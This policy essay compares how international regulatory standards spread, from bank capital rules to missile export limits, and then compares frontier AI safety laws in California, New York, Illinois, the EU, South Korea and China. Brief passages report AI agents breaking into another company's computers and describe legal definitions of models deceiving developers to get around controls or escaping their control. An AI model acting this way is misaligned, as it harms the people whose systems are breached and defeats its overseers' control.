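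Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, also doubts that the countries adjusted to one another as equals, but attributes most of the pressure to the market. Banks often lend to each other without knowing much about each other's finances. Once New York and London had a clear standard, a bank from a country without one looked like a worse risk, so that country's regulator had a reason to copy the standard. Simmons calls any negotiation that follows such a move by the dominant centres "merely splitting hairs", and thinks a race to lower standards was conceivable before there was an obvious focal point but unlikely afterwards.

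Central bankers agreed early in the 1980s that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe, but as Kapstein (1992) points out in *Between power and purpose*, they did not at first agree on what to do about it. They shared this fear for years without producing a rule, then produced one within 18 months of the Anglo-American draft. Both of the sceptical accounts fit this timing better than the official history does.

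The remaining details were valuable, however. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that they had bought long ago and still valued at the original price. The Accord let banks count 45% of the unrecorded gain on such shares as capital. A bank with shares that had cost ¥100 billion and were now worth ¥500 billion could add ¥180 billion to its capital without raising any money. Quillin, in a chapter on how Japan applied the Accord, argues that Japan had considerable influence on the final draft and that financial markets saw it as a victory for Japanese banks. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that those banks' shareholders gained 31.63% and found no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere.

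If Washington did set out to take income from Japanese banks, investors thought it had failed. This suggests that a strong regulator can force others to negotiate and still not get the terms it wants, though it doesn't refute Oatley and Nabors on motive or on the use of pressure. Another study of share prices, *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement* (1990), points to different losers. It covered large, publicly traded banks and found that their shares generally fell when the Committee announced its plan, most of all at banks short of capital.

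Japan's advantage didn't last long either. If the shares in the example fell from ¥500 billion to ¥300 billion, the capital they supplied would halve to ¥90 billion, even though no borrower had defaulted. Japanese share prices did collapse from 1990. Ito and Sasaki found in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* that banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more of a type of debt that counted as capital and to lend less. In 1998 Japan passed a law that let banks revalue their land, which raised their regulatory capital without changing the 8% figure. Allen and Chakraborty (2007) treat this as a divergence from the Accord in *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*.

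The standard spread far beyond the countries that wrote it. A survey of 129 countries in the mid-1990s, which Simmons reports, found that all of them had capital requirements and 92% had a risk-weighted system like Basel's. Most had no obligation to follow the Basel standard. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), a study of 11 developing countries, shows that some adopted the standards even where they fitted badly because local banks and regulators wanted to look respectable to foreign investors and to other countries' regulators. Adopting them could be expensive. When Indonesia moved towards 8% after the Asian financial crisis, recapitalising its banks was estimated to cost nearly 15% of GDP, though the government expected to recover much of that by selling them later.

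In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed more than 130 papers for the Committee to assess whether the ratio had made banks safer. The average ratio at major G10 banks was 9.3% in 1988, so the average bank already met the new standard when the Committee adopted it. The average had risen to 11.2% by 1996, but they could not say how much of the increase was due to the rule and how much to investors, who could now compare banks more easily. They found no persuasive evidence either way on the second aim, fairer competition between countries.

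Banks also found ways around the rule. A loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so banks had an incentive to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had packaged and sold about $200 billion of loans other than mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Not all of this was avoidance, but Jackson and colleagues thought the capital ratio was starting to lose its meaning at some banks.

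The Committee responded by measuring risk more finely, which created a different problem. From the end of 1997, banks could use their own models to calculate the capital required for their trading, and the next version of the Accord, Basel II, let them do the same for loans. Every bank still had to hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, but each bank now helped determine that total. If two banks hold the same portfolio and their models produce risk-weighted values of $50 million and $80 million, the first needs $4 million of capital and the second needs $6.4 million.

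After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee tested how much banks' own risk models disagreed. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used data from more than 100 major banks, 32 of which assessed common exposures, and found considerable variation. That December, the Basel Committee (2013) reported the same for banks' trading models, with more variation for more complex positions. Some disagreement is natural when risk is hard to measure, but Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* shows that estimates for identical hypothetical portfolios differed by more than seems reasonable. Banks also benefit from a low risk estimate, whereas AI institutes that get different results from the same model usually don't. In 2017 the Committee limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement below the standard calculation.

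For most of this time nobody checked whether governments had copied the rules faithfully. The Committee began peer reviews in 2012, when it was nearly 40 years old, and by 2016 it had reviewed how every member applied the risk-based rules. According to the BIS, many members changed their regulations during the reviews to match the standard more closely. A government network can evidently get its members to correct their rules without any power to punish them.

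### Testing a medicine once

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat similar studies, because each regulator specified them a little differently. Regulators and industry associations from the three regions met in Brussels in 1990 and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It writes guidelines on how to test a drug's quality, safety and effectiveness, and each regulator adopts them under its own law.

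One guideline sets how long toxicologists should give a drug to dogs or monkeys to look for damage that develops slowly. European rules accepted six months, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted twelve. In 1998 ICH settled on nine, the midpoint. Players in bargaining experiments also favour equal compromises, but the ICH experts did review past studies to see what a shorter test would have missed. The European Union went on accepting six-month studies, and the FDA can still ask for a full year for some drugs. But companies can usually do as they wanted and file the same nine-month study in all three regions.

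The Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000, may be ICH's most useful product. It sets out the order in which a company presents its evidence, so that the same file can go to several regulators with few changes. The regulators still make their own decisions, and the FDA and its European counterpart sometimes reach different ones from the same evidence. AI institutes could likewise use the same layout for test reports and leave the release decision to each government.

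Some regulators doubted that foreign evidence applied to their own public. Japan had long wanted trials in Japanese patients, because people in different countries may absorb a drug differently or take it alongside different treatments. Another guideline from 1998 lets a regulator accept foreign trials together with a smaller "bridging" study, which checks whether the results hold for its own population. An AI institute in Tokyo could use the same method, accepting a British test of a model's cyber capability and repeating only the part that depends on the Japanese language.

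Large research-based drug companies gained most from common standards, since they apply for approval in many countries at once. Patients got some drugs sooner, and laboratories used fewer animals. Small manufacturers in poorer countries had more to lose, because their governments might adopt expensive quality requirements that neither the manufacturers nor the governments had helped to write. The large companies' role in setting the standards also raises the suspicion of regulatory capture. Much of the saving came from dropping tests, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a committee has dropped a redundant test or a useful one.

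Compliance with ICH guidelines is unusually easy to check. Regulators see every application and inspect laboratories and trial sites, so a company that ignores a guideline risks having its application refused. Companies notice at once if a regulator asks for a study that the guideline says is unnecessary, and they complain. This may be why ICH has lasted. It has revised its main guidelines several times and admitted many more regulators, including China's in 2017.

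### Fourteen days

In 1979 an ethics board advising the US health department proposed that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks out where the body will form, appears at about that age. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people found it hard to regard it as a single individual.

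The biology explains why the limit was around two weeks but not why it was exactly 14 days, since embryos develop at different speeds. A day count was practical because a laboratory could record it and an inspector could check it without taking a view on when life begins. Australia, Canada, Spain and Sweden were among the countries that put 14 days into law, and scientific bodies in the United States and China put it into guidelines. However, Switzerland's limit is seven days, and Germany forbids research that destroys embryos at any age.

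For more than 30 years the 14-day rule barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for that long. Then in 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The new guidelines set no new time limit. They called for public discussion in each country, and for special review of individual proposals where the public supported such work and the law allowed it.

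The rule's long life is less impressive than it looks, because scientists kept it while it forbade only what they couldn't do, and their society relaxed it soon after it began to restrict work they could do. Supporters of the change could fairly reply that the science had also become more valuable, since many pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks. Either way, governments should expect something similar from a release condition that no existing model would trigger. It would be easy to sign, and nobody would learn whether it worked until a developer built a model it covered.

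National laws did not change when the guidelines did, so 14 days remained the legal limit in countries that had enacted it. Advisers in two of those countries have since recommended 28 days, which is as easy to count as 14. The Dutch Health Council did so in 2023 and Britain's fertility regulator in 2024.

Enforcement varied as much as the law. The British regulator licenses each project and inspects the laboratory. Elsewhere, ethics committees, funders and journals did most of the enforcement. A scientist who broke the rule in secret would have had trouble publishing the result, which removed much of the reason to break it. Companies developing AI, however, can profit from a model without a journal's approval.

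### The 300-kilometre line

Seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany. They adopted a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that could carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kg, and 300 km was about the range an attacker would need in the most compact regions where nuclear war seemed possible. The regime now has 35 members. It has no treaty, no inspectors and no secretariat of its own, and each member decides which exports to allow.

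The regime's numerical limits on range and payload gave export officials in seven capitals a common standard to apply, but manufacturers could design around them. Russia advertises an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The BrahMos missile, which India and Russia make together, had a stated range of 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016. Sellers can also trade payload against range, since a missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km will go further with a lighter load. Members therefore judge a missile by the best combination of range and payload it could achieve, regardless of its advertised figures. AI regulators face a similar problem, since a developer can raise a finished model's capability with better tools or more computing time.

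The regime favored its founders from the beginning. They either had missiles already or had an ally that did, while the restrictions fell on governments that wanted to buy missiles and companies that wanted to sell them. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under heavy American pressure. The market also works against the regime because, as Simmons observes about economic sanctions, a rule against supplying something increases the reward for anyone willing to supply it. North Korea never joined and found customers in Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

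Members try to discourage defection by telling each other when they refuse an export, and they are supposed to consult before selling what another member has refused to sell. This deals with the most tempting kind of breach, in which one government turns down a sale and another makes it. If AI regulators likewise told each other whenever they delayed a model over a serious fault, a regulator elsewhere would find it harder to hide a waiver. The missile regime is somewhat less voluntary than its text suggests, because American law has backed its rules since 1990 with sanctions on foreign companies that break them.

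The Missile Technology Control Regime has lasted, but the United States, its strongest member, loosened it in 2020 by deciding on its own to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour as if they fell below the limit. It did so partly because Chinese companies were selling drones to customers whom Washington had turned away. China has never been a member. It promised in 1994 not to export missiles above the limit, but the United States has accused Chinese companies of breaking that promise.

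### Two sets of accounts

When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz first listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to recalculate its results under American accounting rules. A profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion for the same period. Investors stood to gain from a single standard, and in 2001 Simmons expected one to emerge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required American rules from every company listed on an American exchange, European multinationals wanted American capital, and the international accounting body had little credibility without the SEC's approval. In Simmons's view, that body's rules mostly gave American rules a multilateral appearance.

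Most of the world did converge, but on the international rules, now called International Financial Reporting Standards. The European Union required its listed companies to use them from 2005, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most public companies. The EU wanted a common standard that Washington didn't control, and smaller countries found it easier to follow a board in London than the SEC. Market power predicted the outcome less well than it had in banking, because a second market was now large enough to choose differently.

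The American and international accounting boards agreed in 2002 to remove the differences between their rules, and they made progress for several years. In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies that used the international rules to recalculate their accounts under American rules. The EU accepted American accounts the following year. Under this mutual recognition, each side accepted the other's result in place of its own, which removed most of the expense that had made companies want a single standard. In 2012 the SEC's staff finished a long study of whether American companies should switch to the international rules and made no recommendation. The two boards issued nearly identical rules on revenue in 2014, but later adopted different rules on bad loans and parts of lease accounting.

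A conflict between the interests of companies and investors helped to stop the two boards. Many American companies value their inventory by assuming that they sell the newest items first, which lowers their reported profit and their tax when prices are rising. The international rules forbid this method, and American tax law generally allows it only for companies that also use it in their published accounts. Switching to the international rules would therefore have raised these companies' taxes, while the gain in comparability would mainly have helped investors, and neither board could change the tax law.

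The outcome has perhaps lasted because it is tolerable, since investors can read two standards more easily than twenty. Regulators in Washington and Brussels could settle for the same arrangement on AI, accepting each other's test reports, but this would probably weaken the case for ever writing a single protocol.

### Who paid, who checked and what the market rewarded

| Case | Who bore most of the cost | Who could check | Did markets reward compliance? | Result |
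|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel ratio | Banks short of capital | Supervisors and investors, with peer review from 2012 | Yes | In force, often revised |
| Drug tests | Smaller manufacturers | Regulators who read the applications | Yes | In force, with more members |
| 14-day limit | Almost nobody until 2016 | Licensing bodies, funders and journals | A little | Still law in many countries, dropped from the society's list of prohibited research |
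| Missile exports | Buyers and some exporters | Members' own export offices | No | In force, looser for drones |
| Accounting | American companies, had they switched | Auditors and securities regulators | Yes, until mutual recognition | Two standards |

Unequal gains did not prevent agreement in any of the first four cases. In the accounting case, the losers could refuse because they already had a complete, working standard of their own. Developing countries that adopted the Basel ratio had no rival standard that foreign investors would recognise. Isoni and colleagues found something similar with students, who accepted smaller shares quite readily as long as they had no preferred option to hold out for.

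Compliance was easiest to check when the standard was a count or a document that somebody else had to read anyway, and hardest when the published number depended on a measurement outsiders couldn't see. Banks' capital ratios were public, which for years made the system look more uniform than it was. Supervisors found out how much the banks' risk models differed only when they gave many banks the same portfolio to assess. AI institutes in several countries could make this kind of comparison at the start, by running a new protocol on the same model before any government attaches consequences to the score.

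The effect of market pressure is clearest in Simmons's comparison of bank capital standards with money laundering standards. Both came mainly from the United States, with British help, and the United States would suffer if other countries didn't follow. But a country that tightened its money laundering rules drove business away. Each time a country gave up secrecy, secrecy became more valuable to the remaining havens, and bankers in Liechtenstein called even mild reporting duties a direct threat to the country's competitiveness. In 1986 only the United States treated money laundering as a crime. Congress then threatened to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payments system, but the threat achieved little.

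Rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to jointly press governments to act against money laundering. It reviews each member's laws, warns members that fall behind, and tells banks to be wary of countries with poor controls. Turkey changed its law after several years of this pressure. By 2001 almost all industrial countries had made money laundering a crime, though few had copied the American system of reporting every large cash transaction. Capital standards had spread much further in about the same time, with little more than technical help and training courses from Basel.

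A common testing protocol for AI looks more like the bank capital ratio, because a developer can show a recognised result to customers and regulators everywhere. A long delay before release looks more like anti-money-laundering rules, because each country that imposes one makes an early launch more valuable to the countries that don't. Simmons's comparison suggests that governments that want the delay will need a body that can review and embarrass its members and has the backing of at least one very large market.

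### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues try to explain why some crises lead to common rules and others don't. They name four conditions: the harm falls on all the major powers alike, institutions already exist, experts agree on what went wrong, and someone has the authority to act quickly. The 2008 financial crisis met all four, in their view. COVID-19 met few, and governments closed borders and competed for vaccines.

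Banking supports this argument best, though only in part. Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed, and Basel III followed the 2008 crisis. But the 1988 Accord came years after the debt crisis that first alarmed supervisors, and the savings and loan crisis that pushed the Americans to act was an American problem. Convergence didn't require shared harm, because the two largest financial centres could change other countries' choices by themselves. The common standard was also part of what failed in 2008. Jeric, in *Managing risks, preventing crises*, quotes Mario Draghi, later president of the European Central Bank, calling Basel II's shortcomings "one of the major factors of the crisis".

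Drug regulation followed almost the opposite pattern. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and governments responded with much stricter testing laws. They wrote those laws separately, and ICH had to remove the differences between them 30 years later, when there was no emergency. A crisis can produce divergence as easily as convergence if each government is rushing to protect its own public and no common draft exists. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to prepare a common draft, but weakens their more general claim about the effects of crises.

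Neither the 14-day limit nor the missile regime followed a disaster. Embryo research drew attention after a success, the 1978 birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The missile talks grew out of several years of worrying tests and purchases by countries that had not had such weapons before. Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War later helped widen the regime, which was already four years old.

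Accounting is the hardest case for the argument. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 leaders told the two accounting boards to finish converging their standards by June 2011. Countries had shared the harm, the boards had been working together since 2002, and the instruction came from heads of government, but the boards missed the deadline and never finished. The crisis had not given American companies a reason to want the change.

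So in these fields, a crisis was neither necessary nor sufficient for a common standard. Crises seem to have helped most when regulators already had a shared rule and a committee to revise it. This is a loose test, because some crisis nearly always occurs in the ten years before an agreement.

Five cases can't establish much more than that, especially since they are well known largely because the standards were adopted. Proposals that other regulators ignore leave few records, and scholars seldom study them. Dozens of draft rules with round numbers, early backers and easy checks may have failed this way. Without evidence about those failures, nobody can say how much a conspicuous number such as 8% or 14 days improves a rule's chance of adoption. The cases also don't separate causes well, because the Basel ratio had a strong sponsor, a market reward and a visible number at the same time.

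These cases also come from one period. The Anglo-American bank proposal, the missile regime, ICH and the British embryo law all date from 1987 to 1990, when the United States and its allies dominated finance, medicine and advanced weapons. China joined the Basel Committee in 2009 and ICH in 2017, long after others had written the main rules. The American and European negotiation over accounting, which stalled, is the closest case here to two rivals of similar weight settling a standard between them.

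## What frontier AI laws have in common and where they differ

Since 2023, legislatures in Europe, the United States and Asia have written rules for the same few AI companies without a treaty prescribing the content. Their laws have very similar standards for what developers should document, and several use the same compute threshold. They contain much less on how to test a model or when to withhold one from release.

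### Nine frameworks side by side

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine documents as they stood in June 2026. Six are American state bills: California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that 20 companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Caroli and Mehta, who wrote the report, read each text and recorded which measures it contains.

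All nine laws share four duties. A developer must have a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must publish the framework, though it can usually black out sensitive parts. It must also assess what dangerous things its model can do and take steps to reduce the danger.

CSIS overstates the evidence when it calls these duties an emerging global baseline. The sample contains no Asian law. The texts from California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts also borrow heavily from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independently written texts would be.

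The duties also leave the hardest choices to the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets it choose both the thresholds and the tests. Two companies could test for different things, set different thresholds and both comply, so the law does not create a common evaluation protocol. It does require a developer to follow its own framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

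Legislators proposed stronger release standards that did not become law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and an early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden them to release a model that posed too much risk. The three enacted state laws all require developers to publish a report on each new model no later than its release. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to deploy a frontier model until it has filed a statement naming its owners and a contact.

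### Four differences in scope

CSIS finds that the frameworks agree much less on who has duties, which models and risks are covered, and how bad an outcome has to be to count. For example, SB 1047 would have regulated operators of computing clusters as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers.

All the American bills cover models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human oversight. Most also cover models that escape their developers' control. The European code adds wider harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

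The last difference, over how bad an outcome has to be to count, may have the largest practical effect. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In the EU, a single death can count as a serious incident.

If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, its developer might have to report the intrusion to the EU but not to California. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Under California's SB 53, an intrusion that fell far short of catastrophe would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed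 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Six sets of rules

The American rows in the table below are based on the statutes themselves: SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Chinese row is the least certain. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, reports that TC260, the Chinese standards committee, has issued guidance with a special tier for advanced systems trained with roughly 10^26 operations. That approximate figure is enough for a comparison, but a company would need a more precise one to know whether it is covered.

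| | Compute threshold | Risks covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | 10^25, as a presumption | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation and wider harms | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The code requires it, with two exceptions | Binding Act, with a voluntary code on how to comply |
| **California** | Above 10^26 | Weapons, cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers disclose how far they used it | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
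| **New York** | Above 10^26 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as California | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois** | Above 10^26 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Binding from 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |
| **South Korea** | At least 10^26, plus other criteria | Safety risks over the system's whole life | No fixed number of days in the Act's safety article | None in the Act's safety article | Binding since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended at first |
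| **China (TC260)** | Near 10^26 | Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, among many others | "Rapid" reporting | Points towards testing before release | Guidance |

Published summaries get several of these details wrong. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline like California's, but the Act sets 72 hours. New York also sets 72 hours, so California, which legislated first, is now the exception. CSIS also says California's SB 53 takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the correct date, 1 January 2026. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in effect.

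Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties to write, publish and follow a framework, and reviews the developer's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a safety audit of frontier models. The European code comes closer to requiring an outside test, but it lets a developer skip one if the model is similar to another that is already considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

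South Korea's threshold is less clear. Under the draft described in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a system had to reach 10^26 operations and also meet criteria that the science minister would publish. In December 2025, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the version the president signed on 21 January left out the safety provisions. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), written six days later, still gives 10^26, citing the ministry's earlier notice.

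The duty is in the Act, so the doubt is mainly about the number. In August the ministry was still drafting its notice on how companies should carry out that duty. That month BSA, a software trade group, filed comments in Korean, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), asking the ministry to hold off until it had finished revising the law.

Even where the thresholds match, they work differently. California defines a frontier model solely by whether it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the Korean draft, exceeding the threshold was necessary but not sufficient. In the EU, it is strictly neither necessary nor sufficient, because the AI Office can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

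Penalties differ more than thresholds do. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The EU can fine up to 3% of annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. In practice, the shortest reporting deadline may matter more than the largest fine. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company that reports to New York first will have written most of its California report twelve days before it is due.

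New York and Illinois can also let a developer meet a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least equivalent, and Illinois requires that the federal rule include outside audits. This is a form of mutual recognition, but it applies only to federal rules, so neither statute lets a developer submit a European report instead.

### A number that outlived its order

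The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. No model on the market had reached it at the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that it was a placeholder, since the order told the commerce secretary to define better ones.

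President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10^26 operations, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. So no model on the market passed that threshold while the order was in force.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording as the executive order. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, but Wiener put the phrase into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois then used it too, and the wording is specific enough that legislators probably copied it.

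New York is the clearest example of an existing law shaping a later one. Its legislature had already passed a RAISE Act with its own definition of a frontier model. That definition combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost of $100 million and had a separate category for distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's answers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it. The compromise took much of California's wording, including its definition of a frontier model, but kept some of New York's provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fines fell by 90%.

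South Korea set its compute threshold after the American order had been revoked. Its science ministry explained the choice by citing overseas rules such as the American 10^26 standard, and did not claim to have found the point at which models become dangerous.

10^26 is therefore the best candidate for a focal point in AI law, but the case is weaker than the count of five or six adopters implies. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, and a legislator may copy a definition to save work rather than to match what others will do. The convincing cases are New York, which gave up a definition it had already passed in order to match, and South Korea, whose ministry cited other countries' practice as a reason. Lewis's point about precedents applies here, since a past solution can guide people even if it has no authority over them.

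CSIS and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* both mistakenly give the 10^26 threshold in operations per second, which is a speed. The laws count the total number of operations used in training, which Pistillo and colleagues compare to the distance a car has travelled. A computer running at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

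### How many models each line catches

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above only the EU's.

CSIS concludes from this that California's law would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That seems doubtful. Epoch's figures are estimates, and developers often don't publish the information needed to make them. Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, is not among the three. The law also goes by the compute a developer actually used, which the developer knows even if Epoch doesn't. Smaller developers are covered too if their models cross the compute threshold. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to publish a framework, but they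 still have to publish a basic report on the model and disclose critical incidents.

Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators chose the threshold to single out a few exceptional systems, so they would have to raise it to keep it that selective.

The EU and California compute thresholds could coexist for a long time, because the difference doesn't force developers to build anything twice. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations has extra duties under EU law but none under California's.

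### Why the laws resemble one another

The pull of the EU's large market, known as the Brussels effect, is probably not the main reason American frontier AI laws resemble European ones. Companies that must write a safety framework for the EU have less reason to fight one at home, but if this were the main cause, American laws should follow European ones in time and content. Biden's order came out while European negotiators were still working on their rules for general-purpose models, and according to CSIS, the negotiators used its threshold as a benchmark. US states also adopted neither the EU's threshold nor its wider list of risks.

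An Illinois bill shows slight European influence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from the bill that became law, would have shielded developers from some liability if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would have treated developers that agreed to the EU's safety requirements as meeting this condition. This suggests that someone in the Illinois legislature considered the European rules a usable substitute, but it is weak evidence that those rules shaped the other states' laws.

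CSIS prefers a different explanation, that the same people took part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote the expert report that preceded SB 53. Many of the same campaign groups and companies took part on both continents. The California Legislature's official analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the concerns of Secure AI, probably the same group, were addressed in Illinois.

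Shared experts can explain why Brussels, Sacramento and Albany considered the same ideas, but not why only some of those ideas were adopted. Bengio wanted mandatory outside evaluation, saying that companies should not grade their own homework. The European code included a reduced form of it. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it by the final version, and New York dropped it as well.

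Lobbying explains those losses better. CSIS describes industry opposition to the outside evaluations and thinks opposition also defeated the duty to withhold a dangerous model. The four remaining duties added little for the big developers, who were already doing most of what those duties require. The findings at the start of SB 53 state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and New York's law says the same almost word for word. The loss of the more demanding provisions looks much like the convergence on weak rules that Lancieri and colleagues warned about.

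Illinois chose New York's shorter deadline over California's 15 days and made audits compulsory, which suggests that legislators aren't simply settling for the weakest acceptable text. According to Rewind 93.5, the amendments that answered concerns from Anthropic and others clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start by a year, to 2028, but kept the audit requirement. A company that already keeps good records might welcome the requirement, since its competitors will have to pay for audits too.

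The three explanations seem to cover different parts of the result. Experts and existing company practice supplied the common ideas, lobbying removed most of the expensive ones, and copying then settled the wording. California was probably the large market that mattered most in this last step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

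The threshold was the easiest part to copy because it did not restrict anyone in 2023. It became familiar before it began to have an effect, as did the 14-day limit on embryo research.

### What a compute threshold stops measuring

A compute threshold is useful to regulators because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Training at this scale also costs millions of dollars, so the threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using it as a filter to select models for closer examination, because it does not precisely measure how dangerous a model is.

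The filter works only if more computation in training reliably produces a more capable model, as it did for several years. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and researchers had found that its errors fall predictably as computation and data increase. A regulator who knew the size of a training run could therefore roughly estimate how capable the model would be. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this link was weakening because companies were getting more of their gains from other methods.

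One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for solving problems. The American state laws count the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with those in the original training run. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so it is covered, but it would not be if only pretraining counted.

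The laws do not count the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions. If a developer lets the same model work a hundred times longer on each problem, it may solve much harder ones, including problems in hacking or biology, with no change in its training total. A model just below the training threshold could therefore be more dangerous in use than one just above it.

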